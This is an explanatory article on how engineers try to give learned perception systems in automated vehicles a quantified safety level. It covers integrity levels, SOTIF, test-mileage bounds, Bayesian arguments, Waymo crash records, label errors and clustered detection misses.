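# Quantifying the safety of learned perception systems

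## What would it mean to give a perception system a safety level?

Learned perception is the part of an automated vehicle, train, aircraft or robot that uses a model trained on examples, rather than hand-written rules, to turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a description of the surroundings. Giving it a safety level means stating an upper limit on how often it contributes to harm, for example fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of use, and how much confidence the evidence for that limit deserves.

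Engineers have used such figures for decades when building relays, valves and flight computers. The practice suits trained models poorly, because they do not wear out and most of their errors occur while every part of the system is working. Most of the research concerns automated driving, where a trained model must detect people so that the vehicle does not hit them.

### One pedestrian, four stages

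Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, 25 metres ahead of an automated car. In the first stage, sensing, the camera records an image perhaps ten times a second, the lidar receives a handful of laser reflections from her coat, and the radar picks up a faint echo. The data at this stage are pixel values, points in space and echoes, and nothing in them is yet labelled as a pedestrian.

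The next step is inference, in which the trained model, usually a neural network, takes one frame (a single image or lidar sweep) and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Developers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. If the woman's box scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the system misses her at this step, even though the network produced a box for her.

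Fusion then merges the results from several sensors, and tracking links the boxes from frame to frame. Tracking gives the pedestrian's speed and direction, and it can keep her in the system's record when the model misses her for a frame or two. The result is an object list: one pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, two metres right of the lane centre, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. The planner, the software that decides when to brake, works from this list and not from the images. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes this design as "Perceive, Plan, Act", and most of the safety literature assumes it.

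The object list may omit the woman, which is a missed detection (a false negative), or include a person who does not exist, which is a ghost detection (a false positive). It may also list her at the wrong distance or speed, or as a cyclist. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups these errors under uncertainty about existence, state (position and speed) and class. A class error often leads to a state error a moment later, because the software uses different formulas to predict the motion of trucks and cars.

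Oboril and colleagues sort perception errors by whether they make the scene look safer or more dangerous than it is. Missing a pedestrian, or placing her at 40 metres when she is at 25, makes the scene look safer and can keep the car from braking. Errors that make the scene look more dangerous can cause an unnecessary emergency stop, which hurts people mainly when another car follows closely. Many errors do neither, such as a ghost object in a neighbouring lane that the car was not going to enter.

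For this reason, a detector's accuracy is not a measure of its safety level. The academic lidar detector in Oboril and colleagues' experiments finds about nine objects in ten, but that figure does not indicate which objects it misses, for how long, or what the car is doing at the time.

### Risk and integrity levels

Risk, in the automotive standards, combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to people; Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that damage to property does not count. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, splits risk into three factors:

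- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where the failure could hurt someone.
- Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A car that fails to brake for the woman in the dark coat would probably rate near the top on all three. The impact could kill her, cars in cities encounter pedestrians all the time, and neither she nor a passenger in the back seat could do much to prevent it. Putze and colleagues propose that in automated driving the system itself should count among those able to avert harm, since it has taken over from the driver.

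From the three ratings the developer reads off an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. An integrity level is a demand on whoever builds the part that guards against the hazard, and the demand grows with the risk. It does not always contain a number. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, does set numerical limits for its four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists them for functions that work continuously and for functions that act only now and then:

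| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failures per use, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

Civil aviation is stricter still: for failures with catastrophic results, Putze and colleagues cite a target below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In ISO 26262, the failure rates apply to hardware. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits as 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ faults per hour) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B, where one FIT ("failure in time") is one fault in 10⁹ hours. For software, the standard prescribes methods instead. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 required methods, and the expected rigour rises with the ASIL.

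The difference comes from how hardware and software fail. Nobody can predict when radiation will flip a bit in a particular memory chip, but across many thousands of chips such failures occur at a steady rate that manufacturers can measure. According to *SISSA* (2024), a study of vehicle networks, ISO 26262 assumes that each component has a constant failure rate throughout its working life. The inverse of that rate is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. The constant rate makes the arithmetic easy, but it is an idealisation, and *SISSA* instead uses a rate that changes with age.

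Software has no comparable failure rate of its own. A bug is present from the start, the same input in the same state always produces the same output, and only a design change removes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that attempting it does not help uncover the design flaws that cause failures.

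Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, start from the same premise but reach a different conclusion. Some systematic faults survive all testing, likely many of them in trained models, and they add to the real failure rate whether or not a standard counts them. One can estimate the probability that operation will activate these faults. Activation is a matter of chance, even though the program is deterministic, because nobody knows which scene the street will present next. On this reading, a failure rate for a trained model makes sense, provided it describes the model and its surroundings together. The rate may change when the car moves to another city, even if the code stays the same.

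### When nothing is broken

Suppose the car hits the woman because its model has not learned to detect people in dark coats at dusk. Investigators find the camera clean, the processor working and the software unchanged since its release. Functional safety deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor, so it does not cover this crash.

This falls under SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, which means the absence of unreasonable risk caused by insufficient specification or performance rather than by a fault. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, appeared in final form in June 2022. In its terms, dusk and a dark coat form a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that activates an existing weakness in the system. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice plates on the roof of a truck. The sensors of the car behind can observe the truck's load only to a limited degree, so the car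 does not keep the extra distance that the ice calls for, even though every component works as built.

ISO 21448 carries legal weight. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in it, and a German ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. However, Yu and colleagues find that it offers minimal quantitative guidance, and Putze and colleagues found a gap in the definitions. "Hazard" and "triggering condition" both rest on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither automotive standard defines, and the diagrams in ISO 21448 explain that term using hazards and triggering conditions. Putze and colleagues propose starting with harm and building the other definitions on it one at a time.

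A safety level for perception has to cover errors caused by hardware faults, such as a flipped bit, and errors caused by a poorly trained model. Oboril and colleagues treat the rate of perception errors as the sum of the two. Established practice for measuring and limiting failure rates exists only for hardware faults.

### Per hour, per demand, per frame

IEC 61508 uses a failure rate per hour for a function that runs continuously and a probability of failure per demand for one that runs only when needed. Kläs and colleagues describe collision avoidance as a continuous function and a manual safety shutdown as an on-demand one. Perception runs continuously, but it is often natural to count each person who steps in front of the car as one demand.

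To convert one unit into the other, an engineer needs to know how often demands occur. If a car meets ten such people an hour and may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, it may miss at most one person in a hundred million. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses a similar conversion from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety sensors. The permitted probability of a dangerous sensor output depends on the hourly limit and the rate of demands, and at SIL 3 it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

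Developers of trained models mostly measure errors per frame. At ten frames per second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so a model that misses the pedestrian in one frame out of ten thousand would produce 3.6 missed frames for every hour in which a pedestrian is in view. These misses are more dangerous if they cluster. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a model that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. The chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second, or ten frames in a row, is therefore probably far higher than the 10⁻⁴⁰ it would be if frames were independent.

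Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each frame as a new situation and so doesn't account for how long an error lasts. In a recording of 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred separate misses of five frames each both give an error rate of 0.5. At ten frames per second, the long miss leaves someone off the object list for 50 seconds, while tracking might bridge many of the short ones.

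Any bound based on testing also needs a confidence level, because a mediocre model can do well on a sample by luck. Kläs and colleagues work through a simplified case, a component that recognises stop signs. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of it missing a sign, without warning that it may be wrong, is below 0.002. The test set holds 100,000 images of stop signs. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, but to pass, a component must miss fewer than 149. One no better than the limit would pass by luck less than once in 10,000 such tests. At 95% confidence, a component could miss about 176 signs and still pass. The calculation holds only if the labels are correct and the images are a representative sample of the signs that cars will meet.

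### How safe is safe enough?

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that counts as tolerable for the whole vehicle. Yu and colleagues list three established principles for choosing one. Under GAME (from the French for "overall at least equivalent"), a new system must be at least as safe as a recognised existing one. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) uses the natural death rate of particular age groups to set an absolute limit on the risk a new technology may add. Under ALARP, developers reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

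Yu and colleagues argue that automated vehicles have no existing system to serve as a reference, and that there is no settled view of what is reasonably practicable for them. MEM does provide a number, and Kläs and colleagues trace the target values in existing safety standards back to it. They would still apply ALARP alongside any numerical target. For example, the target for a safety warning for operators in a low-risk task can be lax, because an unreliable warning is better than none. A developer could then meet the target while leaving easy improvements undone.

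The human driver is the dominant benchmark in the driving literature. A German government ethics commission stated in 2017 that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a principle also called positive risk balance. Oboril and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver. To measure human performance, they count 19,980 severe accidents over 252.8 billion kilometres on German motorways in 2019. At an assumed average of 100 km/h, that distance takes 2.53 billion hours, which gives one severe accident per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, or more than fourteen years of continuous driving.

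The word "severe" in this calculation appears to be a mistake. Destatis' *Verkehrsunfälle* (2020), the accident report of the German Federal Statistical Office, gives a provisional 19,976 motorway accidents for that year, but this is the number in which anyone was hurt at all. In those accidents 356 people died and 5,835 suffered serious injuries, meaning a hospital stay of at least 24 hours. Every severe accident has at least one such victim, so there were at most 6,191 of them. Dividing the same 2.53 billion hours by each count gives quite different baselines:

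| What counts as an accident | Number, German motorways, 2019 | Human drivers have one per |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured or killed | 19,976 | 1.3 × 10⁵ hours |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | at most 6,191 | 4 × 10⁵ hours or more |
| Anyone killed | at most 356 | 7 × 10⁶ hours or more |

If the target is to match human drivers on severe accidents, the usual figure is too lenient by a factor of at least three. Other authors use a different part of the table. Yu and colleagues take their baselines from earlier work by Berk: 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from American accident data and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ from German motorways. The German figure is one accident in 6.7 million hours, so it very probably counts only fatal accidents. The target rate for a car "as safe as a human driver" can differ by a factor of fifty between papers.

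The target also applies to the whole vehicle, so failures in parts other than perception count towards it. Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors because responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the minimum distance a vehicle must keep, can restrict the planner to safe manoeuvres as long as perception is right. Yu and colleagues neglect planning and actuation because these are mostly deterministic and developers can verify them in simulation. Perception is then allowed nearly all of the vehicle's permitted failures, which is generous and hard to defend where the planner is also a trained model.

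## How much driving would it take to measure the safety level directly?

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to drive the car and count dangerous failures. This treats the car as a black box, so nobody needs to know how its neural networks work. But it takes a lot of driving, because the permitted failure rates are so low that even a mediocre system may get through a long test without a dangerous failure.

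### The zero-failure bound

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving t hours without one is then e^(−λt). To show that the true rate is below λ, a developer has to drive so far that a car exactly at the limit would probably have failed by then. If the required confidence is C, the chance of a lucky clean run must be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives the failure-free driving time:

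t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶) takes 3.0/λ, or 3.0 million, hours of driving without a failure. That is 342 years for one car that never stops. At 99% confidence it takes 4.6 million hours.

If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the developer can continue but must drive until a car at the limit would have only a 5% chance of zero or one failure. That takes 4.7 million hours, 58% more than the 3.0 million needed with no failures. A developer who stops at 3.0 million hours with one failure can claim a limit of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

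The required driving time is inversely proportional to the limit. For the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the test takes 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a hundred cars running day and night 34 years. For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, the same fleet would need about 3,400 years.

The probability that a car which passes is safe depends on which cars developers submit, so the 95% is not that probability. If nearly all the submitted cars were slightly worse than the limit, nearly all the cars that passed would also be slightly worse than the limit.

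### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to American roads. Its benchmark was the human death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars must drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate, to measure it to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The last calculation also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists.

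| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no failure in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the 11 billion miles would rise to 215 billion. A single death during the zero-failure test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

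Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the tester. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013 and may keep falling. They also count deaths. Fatal crashes are rarer, because one crash can kill several people, so a test that counted them would need more miles. The benchmark covers all vehicles on all roads, which suits a car that can drive anywhere, but a robotaxi confined to city streets needs a different one. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot supply the evidence before a car goes on sale.

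Software engineers had run into the same limit long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) showed that measuring the reliability of such programs by direct testing would take far too long. They also rejected two ways around the problem. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs still takes too much testing. Running several separately written versions side by side doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and no experiment of practical length can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

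In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how far ahead a failure-free record supports predictions. An observer who at first finds every failure rate equally plausible should, after t hours without failure, put the probability of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). That is even odds for a second period as long as the first, and one in six for a period five times as long. In a later talk on road testing, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini concludes from this that assessors must also use what they knew before the driving began.

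### Updates, new conditions and different routes

The formula assumes one system in one unchanging environment. The worked example in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses the Poisson distribution and makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance driven, and one event does not make another more or less likely (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

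Software updates are the most obvious problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that every update, perhaps as often as weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, drove roughly 3.5 million driverless miles a week in the first half of 2026. Even if an update reset the count every week, one week would be enough to reveal the difference in injury crashes, because human drivers would have about 13 and Waymo's cars have about two. For crashes with serious injuries, the fleet would need about four weeks without one. For deaths, at the national rate in *Driving to Safety*, it would need a year and a half without one, on unchanged software.

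Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it approves each new release by a separate process. Strigini finds it absurd to treat an updated car as if it had no experience. The surer the developer can be that the update is an improvement, the more of the old record still counts. It is hard to be sure with a trained model, because one retrained on more night images may detect the woman in the dark coat but miss someone it used to detect.

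The surroundings change as well, with the seasons, with each new city, and as more automated cars join the traffic. The roads used in a test may also differ from those in later use. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 48% of the Waymo crashes they studied happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of crashes for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so their record provides no evidence about freeway driving. More generally, if a triggering condition such as dusk is half as common in the test as in later use, the test will show only half of the failures that condition causes.

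### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian inference can combine the miles driven with other evidence. The assessor gives the unknown failure rate a probability distribution, called the prior, based on the design, the simulations and the quality of the development process. Each mile without a failure then shifts the distribution towards lower rates. But engineers can seldom justify a whole distribution. If they pick one for convenience, they claim to know more than they do, and the result can be far too optimistic.

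Strigini and his collaborators therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The engineer states a single degree of belief, q, that the failure rate meets a goal far stricter than the target p. The method then considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. If the record is clean, the least favourable case puts the remaining probability, 1 − q, on rates just above the target, where a system that misses the target has the best chance of going undetected. If the stricter goal is close to zero, the probability that the system meets the target after n failure-free miles is at least

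q / (q + (1 − q) · e^(−pn))

If the target is the human death rate, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets it needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident. That is a quarter of the 275 million in *Driving to Safety*. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs about 470 million. The Bayesian calculation and the zero-failure formula require the same mileage when the prior belief is just under 50%. Below that, the Bayesian calculation requires more miles because its result is a stronger statement. It gives the probability that this car meets the target, whereas the formula is based on the chance that a car exactly at the target rate would pass the test.

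The prior is what reduces the amount of driving required, so it has to be justified. Strigini suggests that strong assurance of a simple safety guard, together with simulation, could support a figure like 90%, but concedes that strong enough claims are not commonly believable yet. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that some of them had presented an earlier Bayesian model for self-driving cars without discussing where this prior knowledge would come from. They try to supply it with failure estimates for the trained model alone.

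Strigini also proposes an easier question, which is how likely the fleet is to have no accident in its next stretch of driving, rather than whether it meets a lifetime rate of 10⁻⁸. If the operator starts out 90% confident that accidents are extremely rare, and one vehicle-year passes without any, the probability of none in the next five vehicle-years is about 94%. If those five also pass without an accident, the fleet has six accident-free vehicle-years, and the operator can run thirty more with the same confidence. The fleet can therefore grow exponentially while the risk at each step stays bounded. But 90 of those 94 percentage points come from the prior. After the same accident-free year, the observer with no prior opinion would put the probability of five more at one in six.

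### Near misses and cheaper tests

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so some researchers use them to estimate how often crashes will happen. For example, they record the shortest time to collision in each hour of driving, fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values, and calculate how often that time should reach zero. This method can work with far less driving, provided that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. Perception errors can break that condition. If a car detects a pedestrian late and brakes hard, its log shows a near miss, but if it never detects her and she jumps out of the way, the log shows nothing unusual.

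Betschinske and colleagues, in a project funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving. They start from the example in ISO 21448 of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason, for instance because of a ghost detection. The criterion is that such braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the total distance driven in a country by its number of rear-end collisions gives the distance per collision. A safety factor makes the criterion stricter, and the Poisson distribution then gives the required test distance. The criterion is already cautious, since most unnecessary braking doesn't cause a collision.

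Driving the resulting distance is expensive for a system that only assists a driver, and unfeasible for higher levels of automation if the distance is derived in the same way. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over need about as much road testing as current assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues assessed methods for reducing the required distance, considering, among other things, whether each method's effect can be quantified and what threatens its validity. Several were promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

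### What the robotaxi fleets have shown

Some of the driving that *Driving to Safety* called for has since taken place, with paying passengers on board. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash reductions against human drivers on similar streets. The counts below follow from those reductions, and the intervals treat the human rate as exactly known:

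| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

These are the company's own figures, but they are based on federally required crash reports and a peer-reviewed method. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied that method to the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's rates were already significantly lower than the human benchmarks for all three outcomes. The largest difference was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

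In a preprint, Teoh and colleagues independently examined about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often do not report real crashes, so the three researchers read every crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, the answer was yes or maybe for 64 crashes. The rate of these crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and the rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

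The two analyses use very different human baselines for injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27 for the wider urban area. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, and a fivefold difference could make a company's cars look much safer. Here, though, the stricter selection of crashes that lowers the human baseline also lowers Waymo's rate, and both analyses put the overall reduction in injury crashes at a little over 80%.

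On these cities' streets, the record is enough to show that Waymo cars have crashes with any injury or with airbag deployment less often than the average human driver. It shows the same for crashes with serious injury, though that evidence is newer and thinner. Injuries fell partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were there to be hurt, but this cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments. The record does not show how the cars compare with a sober and attentive driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted ones. Other American operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

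It is still unclear whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash, but at the human rate in their data, 50 million miles would bring only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about one time in three. Waymo's total has since reached 271 million miles, close to the 275 million in *Driving to Safety*, but that figure is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo gives no separate result for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. At the same human rate, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes, though probably fewer on Waymo's slower streets, so a separate result could soon be informative.

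### Why the record gives no number for perception

Whether a car crashes depends not only on perception but also on the planner, the brakes, the remote staff who advise the car, and other road users. To calculate a failure rate for perception, an investigator would need to know what was on the object list before each crash, and how often the list was dangerously wrong without a crash because a pedestrian stopped or another sensor made up for the error. The public reports do not provide this information. Their descriptions often lack detail, and companies black out parts of them.

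The crashes that the car itself caused are not a reliable upper limit, because when a car brakes for a ghost detection and is hit from behind, the crash looks like the other driver's fault. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in five more. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for that second figure includes zero. Unnecessary braking may be part of the reason, but the crash reports cannot show whether it is.

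Even with complete logs, 271 million miles would be too few to demonstrate SIL 3 at 95% confidence. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that distance takes about 11 million hours. If the logs contained no dangerous perception failures, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, nearly three times the SIL 3 limit.

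## Why do the usual failure-rate methods not fit learned perception?

To find the failure rate of a memory chip, a manufacturer runs thousands of copies and counts the failures. If 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours each and one fails, the estimate is one failure in ten million hours, or 100 FIT. This calculation relies on three assumptions. The first is that failures are random. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) explains that in IEC 61508 this means they occur at unpredictable times because a part has degraded. The second is that failures are independent, so one does not make the next more likely. The third is that the tester knows the correct behaviour, which is easy for a chip because a cell that stored a 1 must return a 1.

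A trained model does not degrade, its errors come in clusters, and the correct output is often a matter of opinion.

### The randomness comes from the street

Like other software, a model that no longer learns in use gives the same output for the same input, so testing 10,000 copies of it on one image provides no more information than testing one copy.

Specialists disagree about how to classify the errors of such a model. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, and *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* infers that the same goes for machine learning, although the standard does not address it explicitly. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls machine-learning models stochastic by nature, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) would give them a share of the budget for random failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating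 System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reconciles the two views for aircraft systems by locating the chance element in the inputs, as Kläs and colleagues do, and turns this into a formula:

P(failure) = Σₓ w(x) · P(x)

Here x is a possible input and P(x) is the probability of encountering it in use. The term w(x) is 1 if the model's output for that input is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model determines w, and all the randomness is in P(x).

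The same formula would work for an ordinary program. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that machine learning brings no new type of failure, since most software fails by producing a wrong output for some input. But a developer can trace an ordinary program's wrong output to a line of code and work out which other inputs that line affects. A neural network has no such line, so the developer can estimate the sum only by sampling inputs, and the sample has to resemble the inputs the network receives in use.

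Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at dusk. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test appear at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.2%. In a northern city in December, that share might be 20%, and the same model would miss 1.1% of pedestrians. A developer who knows both miss rates can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of day and dusk. Conditions absent from the test are harder to account for, because their miss rates have not been measured.

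Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of electric scooters in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Many datasets do not contain them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, and the car might then predict that they will move at walking pace. The Bosch engineers distinguish this kind of change in the world from a mismatch that developers create themselves, for instance by training on images from one camera and fitting another to the car, which changes the pixels even when the street is the same.

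### Confidence scores are not probabilities

The score that a network attaches to each output does not reliably give the missing failure probability. In many networks the score comes from the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 3 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If all the raw scores were twice as large, "pedestrian" would still come first, but with a score of 0.98. Two networks can therefore choose the same class for every object, and so be right equally often, but give very different scores. At most one of them can have scores that match how often it is right.

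Softmax also divides all of the confidence among the training classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. According to Abrecht and colleagues, neural network scores typically need calibration, an adjustment that matches them to observed frequencies. Developers most need a warning on unfamiliar inputs, but the same researchers report that the adjusted scores become less reliable on those inputs.

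### Nobody has fully specified a pedestrian

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. By this definition, a person on the kerb becomes a pedestrian only when they step into the road, but the car should detect them sooner. The definition also leaves open whether the bounding box around a man pushing a bicycle should include the bicycle. A longer definition would settle these cases but leave others open.

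Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) observe in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that the lack of a precise specification is also part of machine learning's appeal, because training can infer from examples what nobody can write down. They propose a contract as a partial specification. If the input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees with at least a stated probability. A contract for detecting pedestrians might set a minimum height in pixels, the share of the body that may be hidden and the permitted percentage of misses per frame. Some failures can then be counted, but only under the conditions that somebody thought to include in the contract.

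A model can also pass such a test for the wrong reasons. Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street photographs and chose ten internal channels that respond to the lower half of the body. These channels were active for 80% to 85% of detected pedestrians, but for at most 25% after the researchers masked the lower half. This drop was expected, since they had chosen the channels for that response, and it does not show that the network missed anyone. But a network that relied on legs could do well on a test in which most legs are visible, and its pass rate would not reveal the weakness.

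### Errors in the answer key

In practice, labels take the place of the missing specification. People draw boxes around the objects in each image, and the test counts any difference from those boxes as an error. But the boxes themselves contain errors. In KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 384 errors in the pedestrian labels of 1,497 images, about one for every four images. In a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. Many of these errors involved clearly visible objects close to the vehicle, including a motorcycle.

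Label errors can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the labeller and the model both overlook a person, the test records no miss. *AutoVDC* (2025) found KITTI boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera, so a test can penalize a camera-based model for misses it could not avoid. The number of label errors is also uncertain. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that there is no single definition of a label error, and its counts vary with the minimum object size and how sure the reviewers had to be.

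Checking labels carefully helps, but not enough for the rates that safety requires. The corrected labels in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* still omit about 0.5% of pedestrians. A model is quite likely to miss the same people, because small, dark or half-hidden people are hard for both labellers and models to detect. If it does, its true miss rate is about half a percentage point higher than the measured rate. That difference is more than twice the 0.2% limit in the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues.

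### Ten misses in a row

Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. In practice, misses cluster, so suppose each of the second detector's misses is followed by another with probability 0.9. Its probability of ten in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. Scoring single frames cannot distinguish the detectors, because both have the same overall miss rate.

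This model is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such chains to simulate missed detections. Real misses can be even more persistent. A detector that always finds nine of ten pedestrians and never finds the tenth also has a miss rate of 10%, and the probability that it misses a randomly chosen pedestrian ten times in a row is 0.1.

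*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an automated car approaching a stopped one. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after missing it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses are enough to cause a crash. With a 10% miss rate, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent, but 2.5% under the Markov chain.

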